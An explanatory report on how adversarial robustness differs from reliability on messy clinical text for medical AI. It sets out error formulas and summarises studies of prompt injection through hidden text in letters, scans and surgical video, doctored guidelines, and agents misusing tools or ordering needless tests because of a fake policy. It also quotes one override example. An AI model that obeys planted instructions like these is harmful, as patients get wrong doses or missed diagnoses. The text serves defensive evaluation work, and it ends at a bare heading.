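# Adversarial robustness and reliability on messy clinical inputs: how they differ and how to evaluate each

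## Two different demands on clinical AI

Hospitals and clinics are trying out AI systems that read parts of the medical record and write summaries, suggested diagnoses, lists of medicines or other text that clinicians then act on. Many of these systems use a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and responds in text. Two properties describe how such a system handles difficult input. Adversarial robustness is how well it keeps giving correct output when someone chooses the input, or alters the system, to make it fail. Reliability on messy inputs is how often it is correct on the imperfect notes, scans and messages that ordinary care produces, when no one is trying to mislead it.

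A clinical AI system can be reliable on messy inputs without being adversarially robust, and vice versa. An assistant that copes well with bad handwriting may still obey an instruction that an outsider hid in a letter, and one hardened against such instructions may still misread a scrawled dose. The literature often calls both properties "robustness", so readers can easily mistake a good result on one for evidence about the other.

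### One wrong dose, two causes

Suppose an assistant in a hospital clinic reads scanned referral letters from outside practices and typed notes from the hospital's own staff, then drafts a medication list for a doctor to sign. A patient takes 50 mg of atenolol, a blood-pressure drug, once a day, but the assistant drafts "atenolol 500 mg".

An attacker could take a referral letter that correctly gives a dose as 50 mg and add, in white type on the white background, an instruction for any software that processes the letter to list 500 mg. The doctor who opens the letter would see nothing odd, but the AI assistant would receive the hidden line with the rest of the text and follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection, which means placing text or image content in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. This example is indirect prompt injection because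 the attacker never talks to the assistant. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties to such an attack: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults. The attack succeeds when the source's content steers the agent even though the source has no authority to direct it.

The other way needs no attacker. A tired doctor writes "50", the pen drags a loop after the zero, and the assistant reads 500. *RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini et al., 2026), which tests how well models transcribe handwritten Indian prescriptions, uses this misreading to explain that the task is so unforgiving because the wrong dose looks just like a correct one by the time it reaches the pharmacist. People make the same kind of error. ISMP Canada, the Canadian Institute for Safe Medication Practices, describes a patient who received 60 units of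 insulin because someone read "6u", meaning six units, as "60".

Nobody could tell from the drafted list which of these had happened. Someone would have to go back to the letter, and to find the hidden line, they would have to look at more than the visible page.

### What the models take in

An LLM receives the hospital's standing instructions, the doctor's request and the referral letter as one continuous text. Nothing in that text reliably keeps the model from treating a sentence in the letter as an instruction, and the hidden line exploits this weakness.

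A model that takes only text needs other software to turn a scan into characters first. If that software outputs 500, the LLM gets 500 with no trace of the doubtful loop. A vision-language model takes both images and text and answers in text, so it can work from the scan itself. In RxScribe Bench, the model gets one prescription image and a list of fields to fill in, with no character recognition beforehand and no second attempt. As Somil and colleagues point out, every character in the output must then come either from the image or from the model's own knowledge. They want the model to use its knowledge for only one field, the active ingredient, since prescriptions usually give just the brand name. But a model may also use its knowledge where it should be reading the image, and present a common dose as a transcription of a blurred one.

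The messy inputs that matter here come in several sorts:

- Handwriting. PSQH's *Misidentification of Alphanumeric Symbols*, an article in a patient-safety trade magazine, tells of a nurse who read 2 mg of the diabetes drug Amaryl as 12 mg, because the final "l" of the name sat too close to the dose.
- Abbreviations. ISMP's *List of Error-Prone Abbreviations, Symbols, and Dose Designations* (2024) warns that readers mistake "U", for units, for a zero or a 4, with a tenfold overdose or worse as the result.
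- Typing errors, from a harmless "diabetees" to a slipped decimal point.
- Omissions, such as a dose without a unit or an allergy that nobody recorded.
- Copied text, as when a doctor pastes last year's medication list into today's note, including a drug the patient has since stopped.
- Dictation errors, where speech software turns "fifteen" into "fifty".

Many of these inputs are recoverable, meaning that a competent human reader can still establish what the writer intended. When an input is not recoverable, the model should abstain by declining to answer, leaving the field blank or asking for clarification. Somil and colleagues count a blurred entry as missed if the model leaves it blank when human annotators could read it, and count a value as fabricated if the model supplies one when there was nothing on the page to read.

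### Where the two properties part

The plainest difference is intent. Someone meant the hidden line to produce a 500, while the 500 from bad handwriting was an accident. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Béji and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between changes that generally reach the input by accident, during measurement or processing, and changes that someone makes to alter a prediction. Intent matters for testing because a person who wants the error will look for an input that produces it, and may try again after failing.

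The wording of an input does not always show whether it is messy or adversarial. In *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of 33 studies, Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) class false information as part of ordinary care if it could plausibly come from a patient's faulty memory, a handover mistake or incomplete documentation, and as intentional misrepresentation if the aim is to deceive. So a false "I take 500 mg" is a messy input if the patient is confused, but closer to an attack if the patient is inflating the dose to get extra tablets. This holds even though the deception happens in an ordinary appointment and the patient may never have heard of the assistant.

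Messy inputs and attacks also have different origins. Messy inputs come from the people and machines that make the record, so a hospital can collect a sample and expect next month's inputs to look broadly similar. Somil and colleagues did roughly this, gathering prescription images one by one from outpatient clinics in India. Attacks can come through anything an attacker can reach, such as a referral letter, a web page that the assistant consults, or the model's training data (corrupting it is called data poisoning). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), therefore classifies attacks by the stage of the system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. A threat model is a description of who the attacker is, what they can access, what they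 want and how many attempts they get. Evaluators need this description in place of a sample, because old records can't contain attacks that haven't been devised yet.

Messy notes are a daily part of clinical work, while attacks are probably rare. As a rough guide to scale, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 embedded instructions on 11,700 pages, or roughly one address in 100,000. The rate in referral letters could be much lower or much higher. A low rate is also not stable. A few recurring templates accounted for most of the instructions found, so a trick that works can spread by copying. A hospital that saw no attacks last year therefore can't conclude much about next year. Past rates are far more useful for messy inputs. If an assistant drafts 1,000 lists a week and gets a dose wrong in one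 of every 500, the hospital should expect about two wrong lists a week until something changes.

Ordinary variation in wording can change a model's output even when the text is legible. Harada (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models*, tested three open models, small enough to run on one workstation, on six invented acute-care cases. Each case was written in 21 wordings that varied in, for example, politeness, urgency and tone. By the last stage of the cases, a model's top-ranked action differed from its top-ranked action under the neutral wording in 25% to 58% of comparisons, depending on the model and the set-up. Some of these differences may be run-to-run randomness. The figures are also not error rates, because Harada did not measure whether any of the answers were correct. They do show that these models could change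 their recommendations without an attack.

The two properties differ most in what counts as a fix. For the misread 50, a hospital could switch to typed prescriptions, buy a better scanner, use a model trained on more handwriting, or have the assistant ask when a digit is unclear. ISMP tells prescribers to write "unit(s)" in full instead of "U". Each of these measures is worthwhile if it reduces errors, and one that removed 99% of misread doses would be a major success.

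None of them helps with the hidden line, because the software can read it perfectly well. Defences against hidden text include removing anything a human reader cannot see and refusing to let an outside document change a dose without confirmation. These defences have to keep working after an attacker learns about them. If a filter catches white type, the attacker can try tiny type or put the words inside an image. Blocking 99% of known attacks may therefore provide little protection if the attacker can find the remaining 1% and use it repeatedly.

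Having a doctor compare the draft with the letter helps in both cases. It helps more against the hidden instruction, because the visible page gives 50 mg and the mismatch is obvious. With the handwritten dose, the doctor sees the same ambiguous loop that misled the assistant and may misread it too.

### How the literature uses the words

Researchers do not consistently use the terms "reliability" and "robustness" to separate these two demands. Chang and colleagues define reliability as the consistency and dependability of a model's outputs, and robustness as the ability to maintain performance despite perturbations (controlled changes made to an input to see whether the output changes), shifts in the data or changes of context. By that definition, attacks and typing errors can both test robustness. The survey *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering* (2025) likewise groups paraphrased questions,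 unfamiliar inputs and adversarial inputs under robustness. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) instead makes robustness one of four parts of reliability, alongside consistency, predictability and safety.

NIST has used "robustness" in two ways. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI risk framework that is now under revision, defines reliability as performing as required under given conditions and robustness as maintaining performance under a variety of circumstances. It covers attacks such as data poisoning under a separate heading, "secure and resilient". In NIST's 2025 attack taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues use "robustness" to mean the ability to withstand attacks, cite the earlier framework for the word, and exclude non-adversarial failures such as inaccuracy. A vendor could therefore cite NIST when calling a product "robust" in either sense.

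Some authors distinguish the two demands. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics* divides robustness into natural and adversarial branches, and Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, uses "natural robustness" for stability under benign changes, such as writing "five mg" for "5 mg". But general usage of "robustness" is very loose. Balendran and colleagues found eight concepts of robustness across 274 publications on machine learning in healthcare. The eight cover attacks and accidental changes to the input, as well as missing data, wrong labels in the training set and use on a new population.

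*CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tested 13 models on health questions in 15 languages, shows the problems that can arise from confusing adversarial robustness with reliability on messy inputs. It first distinguishes robustness from adversarial attacks, describing robustness as a matter of typical use, with noisy inputs and informal language. It then lists "adversarial attacks" as one of its robustness tests. That test involves no attacker and instead alters the questions with misspelled medical terms, mixed languages, irrelevant but plausible medical text, confusing abbreviations, or all of these together. Its stated purpose is to simulate real-world variability. The score is the similarity between a model's answers to the original and altered questions, so a model that gives the same wrong answer twice scores well.

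CLINIC tests real attempts at manipulation separately, under "safety", using jailbreak prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA, an open model, was one of the two best performers on the test labelled adversarial, but it resisted only 33% to 41% of the jailbreak prompts, depending on the language group, compared with 55% to 69% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A hospital that chose DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA for its "adversarial" score would know something about how it handles misspellings, but almost nothing about whether it resists hidden instructions. Newer models may do better on both tests, but the label would be just as misleading.

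From here on, this report uses "adversarial robustness" and "reliability on messy inputs" only as defined at the start. "Reliability" here means correctness, which differs from how Chang and colleagues use the word. An assistant that reads 500 from the same scan every time is consistent, but the patient still gets ten times the intended dose.

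## Worst-case error and everyday error compared mathematically

Everyday error is an average over patients' notes and over the mess that ordinary care adds to them. Adversarial error is also an average over notes, but it counts only the worst result an attacker could cause for each note. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) gives formulas for both in the context of image classifiers, and they need only small changes to fit clinical text.

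### The two formulas

Everyday error is

$$R_{\text{everyday}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim N}\big[\ell(h(t(x)),\,y)\big]$$

- $x$ is a clean version of an input, such as a referral letter that legibly says "atenolol 50 mg", and $y$ is the correct output for it.
- $D$ is the stream of cases the hospital sees, and $(x,y)\sim D$ means one case picked at random from that stream.
- $t$ is a change to the input, such as a stray loop after the zero or a misspelled drug name, and $t(x)$ is the letter after the change.
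- $N$ describes how often care produces each change, so common kinds of mess count for more than rare ones. It includes "no change".
- $h$ is the AI system, and $h(t(x))$ is its output.
- $\ell$ is the loss, a number for how bad the output is. The simplest choice is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one, which makes the average an error rate. A hospital could also give a tenfold overdose a larger loss than a misspelled name.
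- $\mathbb{E}$ means "the average over".

Adversarial error replaces the inner average with a maximum:

$$R_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{t\in\Delta}\,\ell(h(t(x)),\,y)\Big]$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of changes that the threat model allows, for example "up to 200 words of invisible text anywhere in a referral letter". These changes have no probabilities attached. If even one of them produces a wrong dose, the letter counts as a failure, however unlikely that change is to occur by accident.

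Suppose a note has ten equally common wordings and the assistant gets nine of them right. The everyday error on that note is 10%. If an attacker can choose among the same ten wordings, the adversarial error is 100%.

### When one error limits the other

An average can't exceed the maximum. So if every change to a note that arises in clinical care also belongs to $\Delta$, the average loss on each note is at most the worst loss an attacker could cause, and $R_{\text{everyday}} \le R_{\text{adv}}$. An assistant with 1% adversarial error would then have at most 1% everyday error.

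This condition rarely holds. The set for a hidden-text attack contains letters with invisible lines added, and no amount of invisible text turns a neat "50" into a scrawled one. Let $q$ be the share of everyday inputs whose mess falls outside $\Delta$. (Clean letters count as inside, since an attacker can always leave a letter alone.) With a loss of 0 or 1, the most anyone can conclude is

$$R_{\text{everyday}} \le R_{\text{adv}} + q$$

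because the assistant might get every one of the outside inputs wrong. If half of a clinic's letters are handwritten and the attack test covers only typed ones, a perfect attack score is compatible with an everyday error of 50%. If all of them are handwritten, the limit is 100%, which is true of any system. Passing the attack test then implies nothing about handwriting.

If an attacker can send the same kinds of input as everyone else, as with a chatbot that patients type into, the attacker can trigger every everyday error too. Adversarial error therefore can't be lower than everyday error in such a system. Securing it requires fixing everyday errors, but that isn't enough, because the average error can be tiny while the maximum is 1.

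The maximum also poses a practical problem, because nobody can try every member of a large $\Delta$. Testers search for damaging changes and report the worst one they find, so their estimate of the maximum can be too low but not too high. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore treats an attack search as giving only an upper bound on worst-case robustness, and looks to theory for a lower bound. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, ran up to 512 rounds of edits with 256 candidates per round, and found that smaller searches made models look more robust than they were.

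Guessing the worst wording in advance doesn't work well either. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) reports that earlier researchers could hardly detect it from how improbable each wording was under the model, or from the model's own preferences. The paper's own experiments found a partial clue in the model's internal representation, where the worst paraphrase tended to lie further from the original question than other paraphrases did.

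### Two systems with the same everyday error

Suppose an attacker can reword a note as often as they like and wins as soon as one version produces a wrong answer. Two systems each have 2% everyday error. In system A, every rewording of any note has an independent 2% chance of producing a wrong answer. In system B, 2% of notes get a wrong answer however they are worded, and the rest never do.

If a note fails with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of no failure in $k$ attempts is $(1-p)^k$, so the attacker succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula for repeated attempts to solve a maths problem or jailbreak a model. The table adds an intermediate system C, in which 10% of notes each fail on 20% of rewordings and the others never fail.

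| System | Everyday error | Attacker succeeds within 10 rewordings | Within 50 | Within 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: every note fails on 2% of rewordings | 2% | 18% | 64% | 87% |
| B: 2% of notes always fail | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| C: 10% of notes fail on 20% of rewordings | 2% | 9% | 10% | 10% |

An evaluation that uses each note once would give about 2% for all three systems. Telling them apart requires testing them on several rewordings of the same note.

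Real models are more complicated than any of these. Schaeffer and colleagues studied attempts to jailbreak several AI models with 159 harmful requests. Each request followed the formula, but the chance of success on a single attempt varied widely, and for most models it was close to zero on many requests. These resistant requests slowed the growth of the overall success rate. Llama 3 8B had no such group, and the attackers broke it on every request within the number of attempts allowed.

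A doctor who uses the assistant once on each of 100 different notes would see no difference between A and B. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines the aggregate risk over $n$ queries as $1-\prod_{i}(1-p_i)$, the chance that at least one of them goes wrong. For 100 notes picked at random, this is 87% in system A and also in system B, where each note has a 2% chance of being one that always fails. A threat model therefore has to state whether the attacker wants a wrong answer for one particular patient or for any patient. System B resists the first attacker on 98% of notes but gives the second an 87% chance of success over 100 notes.

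The systems also need different fixes. In system A, the hospital could have software reword each note three times and take the majority answer. The final answer would then be wrong only if at least two of the three were wrong, which cuts everyday error from 2% to about 0.12%. Voting doesn't help system B, because the same notes fail however they are worded. Someone has to find out what those notes have in common, perhaps an abbreviation the model doesn't know. Voting would also make system A harder to attack, but a real attacker would look for a wording whose effect survives the rewording, and the failures would then no longer be independent.

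Robey and colleagues propose a measure that lies between the average and the maximum. A note counts as a failure if more than a chosen share $\rho$ of randomly drawn changes lead to a wrong answer. With $\rho$ at 5%, system A fails on 0% of notes and system B fails on 2%. With $\rho$ at 1%, system A fails on 100%, because it gets more than 1% of each note's rewordings wrong, and system B still fails on 2%. A hospital could use this measure to check that no group of patients gets much worse service than the average suggests. It is a poor guide to security, because an attacker will look for the rare changes that the measure leaves out.

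### The link between noise and attack in images

The best-known argument that the two properties go together comes from work on older image classifiers. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) treated an image as a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value, and asked how far a correctly classified image is from the nearest point that the classifier gets wrong. This question has an exact answer if the boundary between right and wrong is flat.

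Add Gaussian noise to the image, meaning an independent random amount on each pixel value with standard deviation $s$. If the classifier gets a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies wrong, the distance from the clean image to the boundary is

$$d = -s\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the point on a standard normal curve that has a share $\mu$ of the curve below it. For 1% error this is −2.33, so the boundary lies $2.33s$ away.

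A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has $224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$ values, so a typical noise vector has length $s\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about $388s$. Random noise of this length crosses the boundary only once in a hundred tries, while an attacker can cross it with a step about 167 times shorter.

The difference arises because only movement straight towards the boundary brings an image closer to it. Random noise spreads its length over 150,528 directions, and typically only about $s$ of that length lies along the direction to the boundary. The attacker puts the whole step into that one direction and, averaged over the image, changes each value by only about $0.006s$. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) cites earlier theory that shows the same pattern for linear classifiers, where the ratio between robustness to random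 noise and robustness to attack grows with the square root of the number of dimensions.

Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, but Ford and colleagues found that the formula's predictions were close for several of them. One network mistook 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph for a miniature poodle. The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. When they counted any wrong class as an error, they found one much closer, at 0.024.

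They concluded that errors under noise and errors under attack are two signs of the same weakness. Their training experiments partly support this. Training on attacked images improved performance on noisy and blurred ones, and training on noise gave some protection against attack. But training on attacks made performance worse on fog and low contrast. Accuracy on the most severe contrast change was 55%, compared with 85% for a network with ordinary training. So even for images, a defence against attack could make a model less reliable on the kind of flaw a poor scanner might produce.

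File compression also had a large effect with no attacker involved. A network trained on noise correctly classified 57% of very noisy images when Ford and colleagues added the noise in memory, but only 10% of the published versions of those images, which had gone through JPEG compression. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

### Why the calculation does not carry over to text

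Text can't be changed gradually, as a pixel's brightness can. The number of changed characters is a poor measure of distance between texts, because adding one zero to "50 mg" multiplies the dose by ten, while rewriting "one tablet a day" as "1 tab daily" changes most of the characters but not the dose. In *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) criticise tests that search within a fixed distance because the resulting inputs are not guaranteed to resemble real ones. For medical text, they would prioritise typing errors and distracting medical information over random character changes.

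Ford and colleagues also assume that noise never changes the correct answer. That is reasonable for grain in a photograph, but a slipped decimal point turns the text into a clear statement of a different dose.

A language model's tokenizer first splits text into chunks, and one typing error can split a drug name into quite different chunks. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) found that models responded to random word-level noise in a shared way, but their responses to random character-level noise differed depending on how each model's tokenizer split the damaged text. A hospital therefore can't assume that one model's results on typing errors will hold for another.

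Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, identify a problem with relying on distance to the boundary. They made random changes to prompts that preserved the meaning, such as keyboard typos and altered formatting, and examined the internal values of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The changes scattered these values and, for many of them, also shifted the average away from the original value. A clean note can therefore be far from the boundary while its typical misspelled version is close to it or already across it.

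Zhou and colleagues also found that the models' internal features for each task varied mainly along four or five directions, whereas the large gap in the image calculation depends on thousands. In five dimensions, the flat-boundary formula gives a typical noise length of $2.24s$, slightly less than the $2.33s$ to the boundary, so the attacker's advantage over random noise disappears. Language models are still vulnerable to other attacks, such as a hidden instruction to list 500 mg. The model follows that instruction as a readable sentence, and its effect has little to do with small steps towards a boundary.

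### Whether the two properties go together in language models

The evidence from language models suggests that protection against one kind of problem input often doesn't carry over to another, although no study here tests the exact pair that matters to a hospital, messy clinical text and planted instructions. The most detailed results come from Tamber and colleagues, who studied models that score texts. These include rerankers, which sort search results by relevance and can decide which documents an LLM sees. The team trained the models against different attacks, then tested each model against the other attacks. The table gives the results for rerankers at medium training strength. Edits are inserted, deleted or swapped characters and words. The injection is an unrelated sentence added to a relevant passage, and it succeeds if it raises the passage's score.

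| Training | Success of edit attacks | Success of sentence injection |
|---|---|---|
| No attack training | 94.2% | 21.1% |
| Against edits | 75.6% | 23.0% |
| Against injected content | 96.2% | 0.2% |
| Several methods combined | 80.8% | 0.3% |

Training against only edits or only injection did not help with the other, while combined training helped with both. Reward models, which score an LLM's answers during training, were a partial exception, because training them against injection also cut the success rate of edit attacks from 93% to 85%. The edits look like typing errors, but a search algorithm chose them to make the model fail, so these results compare two kinds of attack rather than attacks and everyday errors. They still give a hospital good reason to doubt that a model trained on misspellings will resist planted text.

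Larger models don't reliably get better at both handling unfamiliar data and resisting attacks. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) examined models that find documents by comparing numerical representations of text. As the models grew, their performance on unfamiliar data followed a regular curve. Their resistance to attack followed the same general trend but fluctuated widely, and it fitted a regular curve only after the models were trained on attacks.

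Increasing model size also helps with some everyday variations more than others. *FLUKE* (2025) tested three sizes of Llama 3.1 on altered maths problems and gave each an "unrobustness" score, where lower is better. For spelling changes, the score fell from 10% in the smallest model to 2% in the middle one, with no further gain in the largest. For negation, the scores were 22%, 17% and 18%, from smallest to largest. A larger model may therefore handle "diabetees" well but still misread "no history of diabetes".

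General improvements in models have not removed their sensitivity to wording. In *Brittlebench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much accuracy under word-level changes as open-weight models did, although commercial models had higher average scores. Later models may be less sensitive, but a high score on clean questions is not evidence that they are.

Better accuracy can come with weaker resistance to attack. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) measured small models before and after further training on a specific task. On a hate-speech dataset, GPT-2's accuracy rose by 3.67% on average, while the success rate of attacks rose by 20.4%. These models are old and tiny by current standards, so the figures won't apply to newer ones, but the risk probably will. A hospital that trains a model further on its own notes should therefore repeat the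 attack tests afterwards, even if accuracy has improved.

*On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (Yang, Tab and colleagues, 2024) compares the two properties directly, using attack benchmarks for one and unfamiliar data, including 100 medical diagnosis cases, for the other. The correlation was roughly zero for one model, negative for a second and positive for a third. Three models and four test sets are too few to establish a general relationship.

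The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) offers an argument for a positive link, proposing that making a model less sensitive to prompt wording also makes it less vulnerable to attack. This is plausible for attacks that work by rewording. If better training cut system A's failure rate from 2% to 0.2% per rewording, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed on 18% of notes instead of 87%. But the argument doesn't apply to the hidden line in the referral letter. That attack exploits the model's tendency to follow instructions, and a model that handles text better, including text with typing errors, may follow them more reliably.

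Some repairs aim only at everyday error. Zhou and colleagues corrected for the average shift they found inside the models. They selected tasks on which typos and similar changes reduced accuracy, and on those tasks the correction recovered 51% to 66% of the lost accuracy, depending on the model. It also lowered accuracy on clean prompts by 1% to 16%. They present the method as a way to improve typical performance under random changes, and don't claim that it protects against someone who picks the changes.

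### What counts as a correct response

Both formulas compare the system's output with $y$, the correct answer for the clean note. This works only if altering the note doesn't change the correct answer. In clinical text, alterations often do change it, so an evaluator has to decide the right response to each altered note before calculating any error rate.

If the noise is recoverable, the answer should stay the same. If a letter contains "atenalol 50 mg once daly", the assistant should list atenolol 50 mg once a day. Asking the doctor to confirm it would be a small error, because querying every misspelling wastes time and teaches doctors to click through the assistant's questions without reading them.

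If the information is lost, the assistant should abstain or ask. Suppose a stain covers the dose, so that the letter reads "atenolol", then a blot, then "mg". The dose in the clean letter was 50 mg, but nobody can recover that from the stained page, so the assistant should leave the dose blank and ask the practice that sent the letter. Xian and colleagues make the same distinction in their examples. Their pharmacy chatbot has to cope with typos and paraphrases but may refuse a request if the patient won't give enough information, and their radiology assistant may refuse an image of very low quality.

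Many tests score this case incorrectly. A common measure is the flip rate, the share of cases in which a perturbation changes the model's answer. By that measure, an assistant that leaves the stained dose blank fails because its answer changed, while one that guesses 50 mg because it is a common dose passes. Evaluators can avoid this by assigning a loss to each kind of response. If a wrong dose has a loss of 1 and a question has a loss of 0.05, asking has the lower expected loss whenever the chance of a wrong answer is above 5%.

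If someone has planted an instruction, the assistant should ignore it and flag it. The dose in the visible text is 50 mg, so the list should say 50 mg, as it would have without the hidden line. Abstaining on the dose would be a mistake, since the letter has all the information needed, and it would let an attacker block the assistant's work just by adding text. The doctor also needs to know that someone has tampered with the letter, because the same person may have altered the visible text in a way the assistant can't detect.

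One letter can call for all of these responses. It might misspell atenolol, have a stain over the dose of ramipril (another blood-pressure drug), and contain a hidden line about 500 mg. The correct draft then lists atenolol 50 mg, leaves the ramipril dose blank with a question, and includes a warning to the doctor about the hidden text.

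## How deliberate attacks on clinical models work

Anyone who can send the hospital a letter could plant a hidden line like the one in the atenolol letter. Other attacks require access to the application that passes messages to the model, to the model's training data, or to the exact pixels of a scan. The access required largely determines who could carry out an attack and what could stop it. Researchers have tried each of these types of attack in laboratories and simulations.

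### Documents and images

The hidden line in the letter is an indirect prompt injection. In a direct injection, the user types the malicious instruction. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, an overview of the risks to health systems, gives the example of a user who tells a badly secured system to ignore its instructions and list all patients with HIV.

Planted text can contain persuasive claims instead of commands. *The Model Knows Better* (2026), which proposes a defence for groups of medical models that discuss a case before deciding, also counts persuasive text as an attack, such as a fake note about expert consensus. Persuasion is harder to filter out than a command because real letters are full of other doctors' opinions, which the assistant is supposed to take into account.

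*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026), a benchmark of medical prompt injections, tested 13 open models on both kinds of attack. The malicious instruction was either in the user's medical question or in a document supplied with it, such as a fake guideline update. A separate LLM graded the harm in each answer from 0 to 4. The table gives the results for two of the models. "Moderate" means grade 2, and "serious" means grade 3 or 4.

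| Model | Direct: moderate or serious harm | Direct: serious harm | Indirect: moderate or serious harm | Indirect: serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 78% | 66% | 53% | 8% |
| Meditron 70B (adapted to medicine) | 97% | 94% | 81% | 53% |

Indirect attacks on Qwen worked about two-thirds as often as direct ones when the threshold for success was moderate harm, but about an eighth as often when it was serious harm.

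These rates are rough because each model faced only 67 direct and 64 indirect attacks. Across the whole study, the grading model gave an unusable response 27% of the time, and the team counted those cases as harmful, a cautious choice that may inflate the higher rates. Every indirect test also gave the tampered document directly to the model, whereas a real attacker would first have to get it into the hospital's library, and the search software would then have to select it.

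A tampered document can mislead a model even if it contains no instructions. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, from February 2026, models had to tell genuine clinical guidelines from doctored ones in 10,500 trials. They picked the doctored version 40.6% of the time, where random choice would give 50%. Versions that left out a drug warning misled them most often, in 61.7% of trials, compared with 43.8% for versions containing planted instructions. A missing warning leaves nothing suspicious in the text, so the model has to already know that the warning should be there. Models built to reason at length before answering chose correctly 71% of the time on average, compared with 57% for the others.

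Images can carry instructions too. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer, including CT scans, ultrasound, skin photographs and tissue slides. They added an instruction to report the organ as healthy, placing it in the text sent with the image, in the image itself or in the image sent just before it. Some versions used lettering so small or faint that a person would probably overlook it.

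| Model | Cancers missed without the instruction | Cancers missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The usual measure of such attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attacked cases in which the attacker gets the intended wrong output within a stated number of attempts. Clusmann and colleagues in effect subtracted the cancers that each model missed without an attack, and report rates from 33% for Claude 3 Opus to 67% for GPT-4o. Without that subtraction, the rates would have included many everyday errors. Faint lettering worked about as well as obvious lettering on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but less well on the two Claude models.

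All four of those models date from 2024. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested somewhat newer models on 100 clips of surgical video. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted best, but its accuracy still fell from 80% to 50% when false text stayed on screen for the whole clip, and to 71% when the text appeared only near the start. The team also had the models describe the colour, flow, source and amount of any bleeding before reaching a verdict, which made one model more vulnerable and another less. The false text corrupted these descriptions too, so a surgeon who read the model's reasoning might not find the mistake.

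Clusmann and colleagues list blackmailers, malicious insiders and politically motivated groups among the possible attackers, and note that scans often reach a hospital from outside imaging centres, sometimes on an unprotected disc. The sender of a letter or scan needs no access to the model, but normally doesn't see what the assistant drafts, so can't easily learn from a failed attempt. But if the hospital uses a widely available commercial model, the attacker can practise on the same model elsewhere.

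### Agents that read records and use tools

An agent is a model that can take actions, such as searching a database or ordering a test. In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) attacked an application in which an agent reads a patient's hospital record and writes a report that includes whether the patient has Covid-19. He used synthetic records and tested five smaller commercial models as the agent, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. He planted instructions in the record's free-text fields, which a staff member or someone with a stolen account could fill in, and in notes attached to reference X-rays that the agent looks up. In the original application, 42% of the attacks through record fields and 31% of those through X-ray notes succeeded.

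Kearns then compared this application with a redesigned version that divides the work among several agents, gives each one only the data and tools it needs, and screens requests for suspicious text.

| What the attacker wanted | Success in the original | Success after the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| A changed diagnosis, through a record field | 77% | 73% |
| A changed diagnosis, through an X-ray note | 48% | 20% |
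| Private data or hidden settings | 13% | 4% |
| Misuse of a tool | 28% | 0% |
| A different text in place of the report | 40% | 0% |

The redesign stopped seven attacks that had made the original agent misuse a tool. In six, the model still tried to follow the planted instruction, but the software blocked it because the tool wasn't on that agent's list of permitted tools. Such a list can't prevent a false diagnosis, because the agent's job is to write diagnoses. In the atenolol example, tight permissions would stop the hidden line from making the assistant email the patient's record, but not from making it write 500 mg.

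One author at a software company ran this small study on a single application, testing each attack once per model. The difference between the first row and the last two is still large enough to take seriously.

Attackers can also tamper with an agent's tools. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes a simulated attack on an agent running GPT-5.4, in which the description of a test-ordering tool included a fake hospital policy requiring expensive imaging. The agent ordered a colonoscopy and an MRI scan for a patient with straightforward haemorrhoids. A single example can't show how often this would work, but it suggests a motive, since a provider that charges for each test would profit.

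### The hidden prompt of an application

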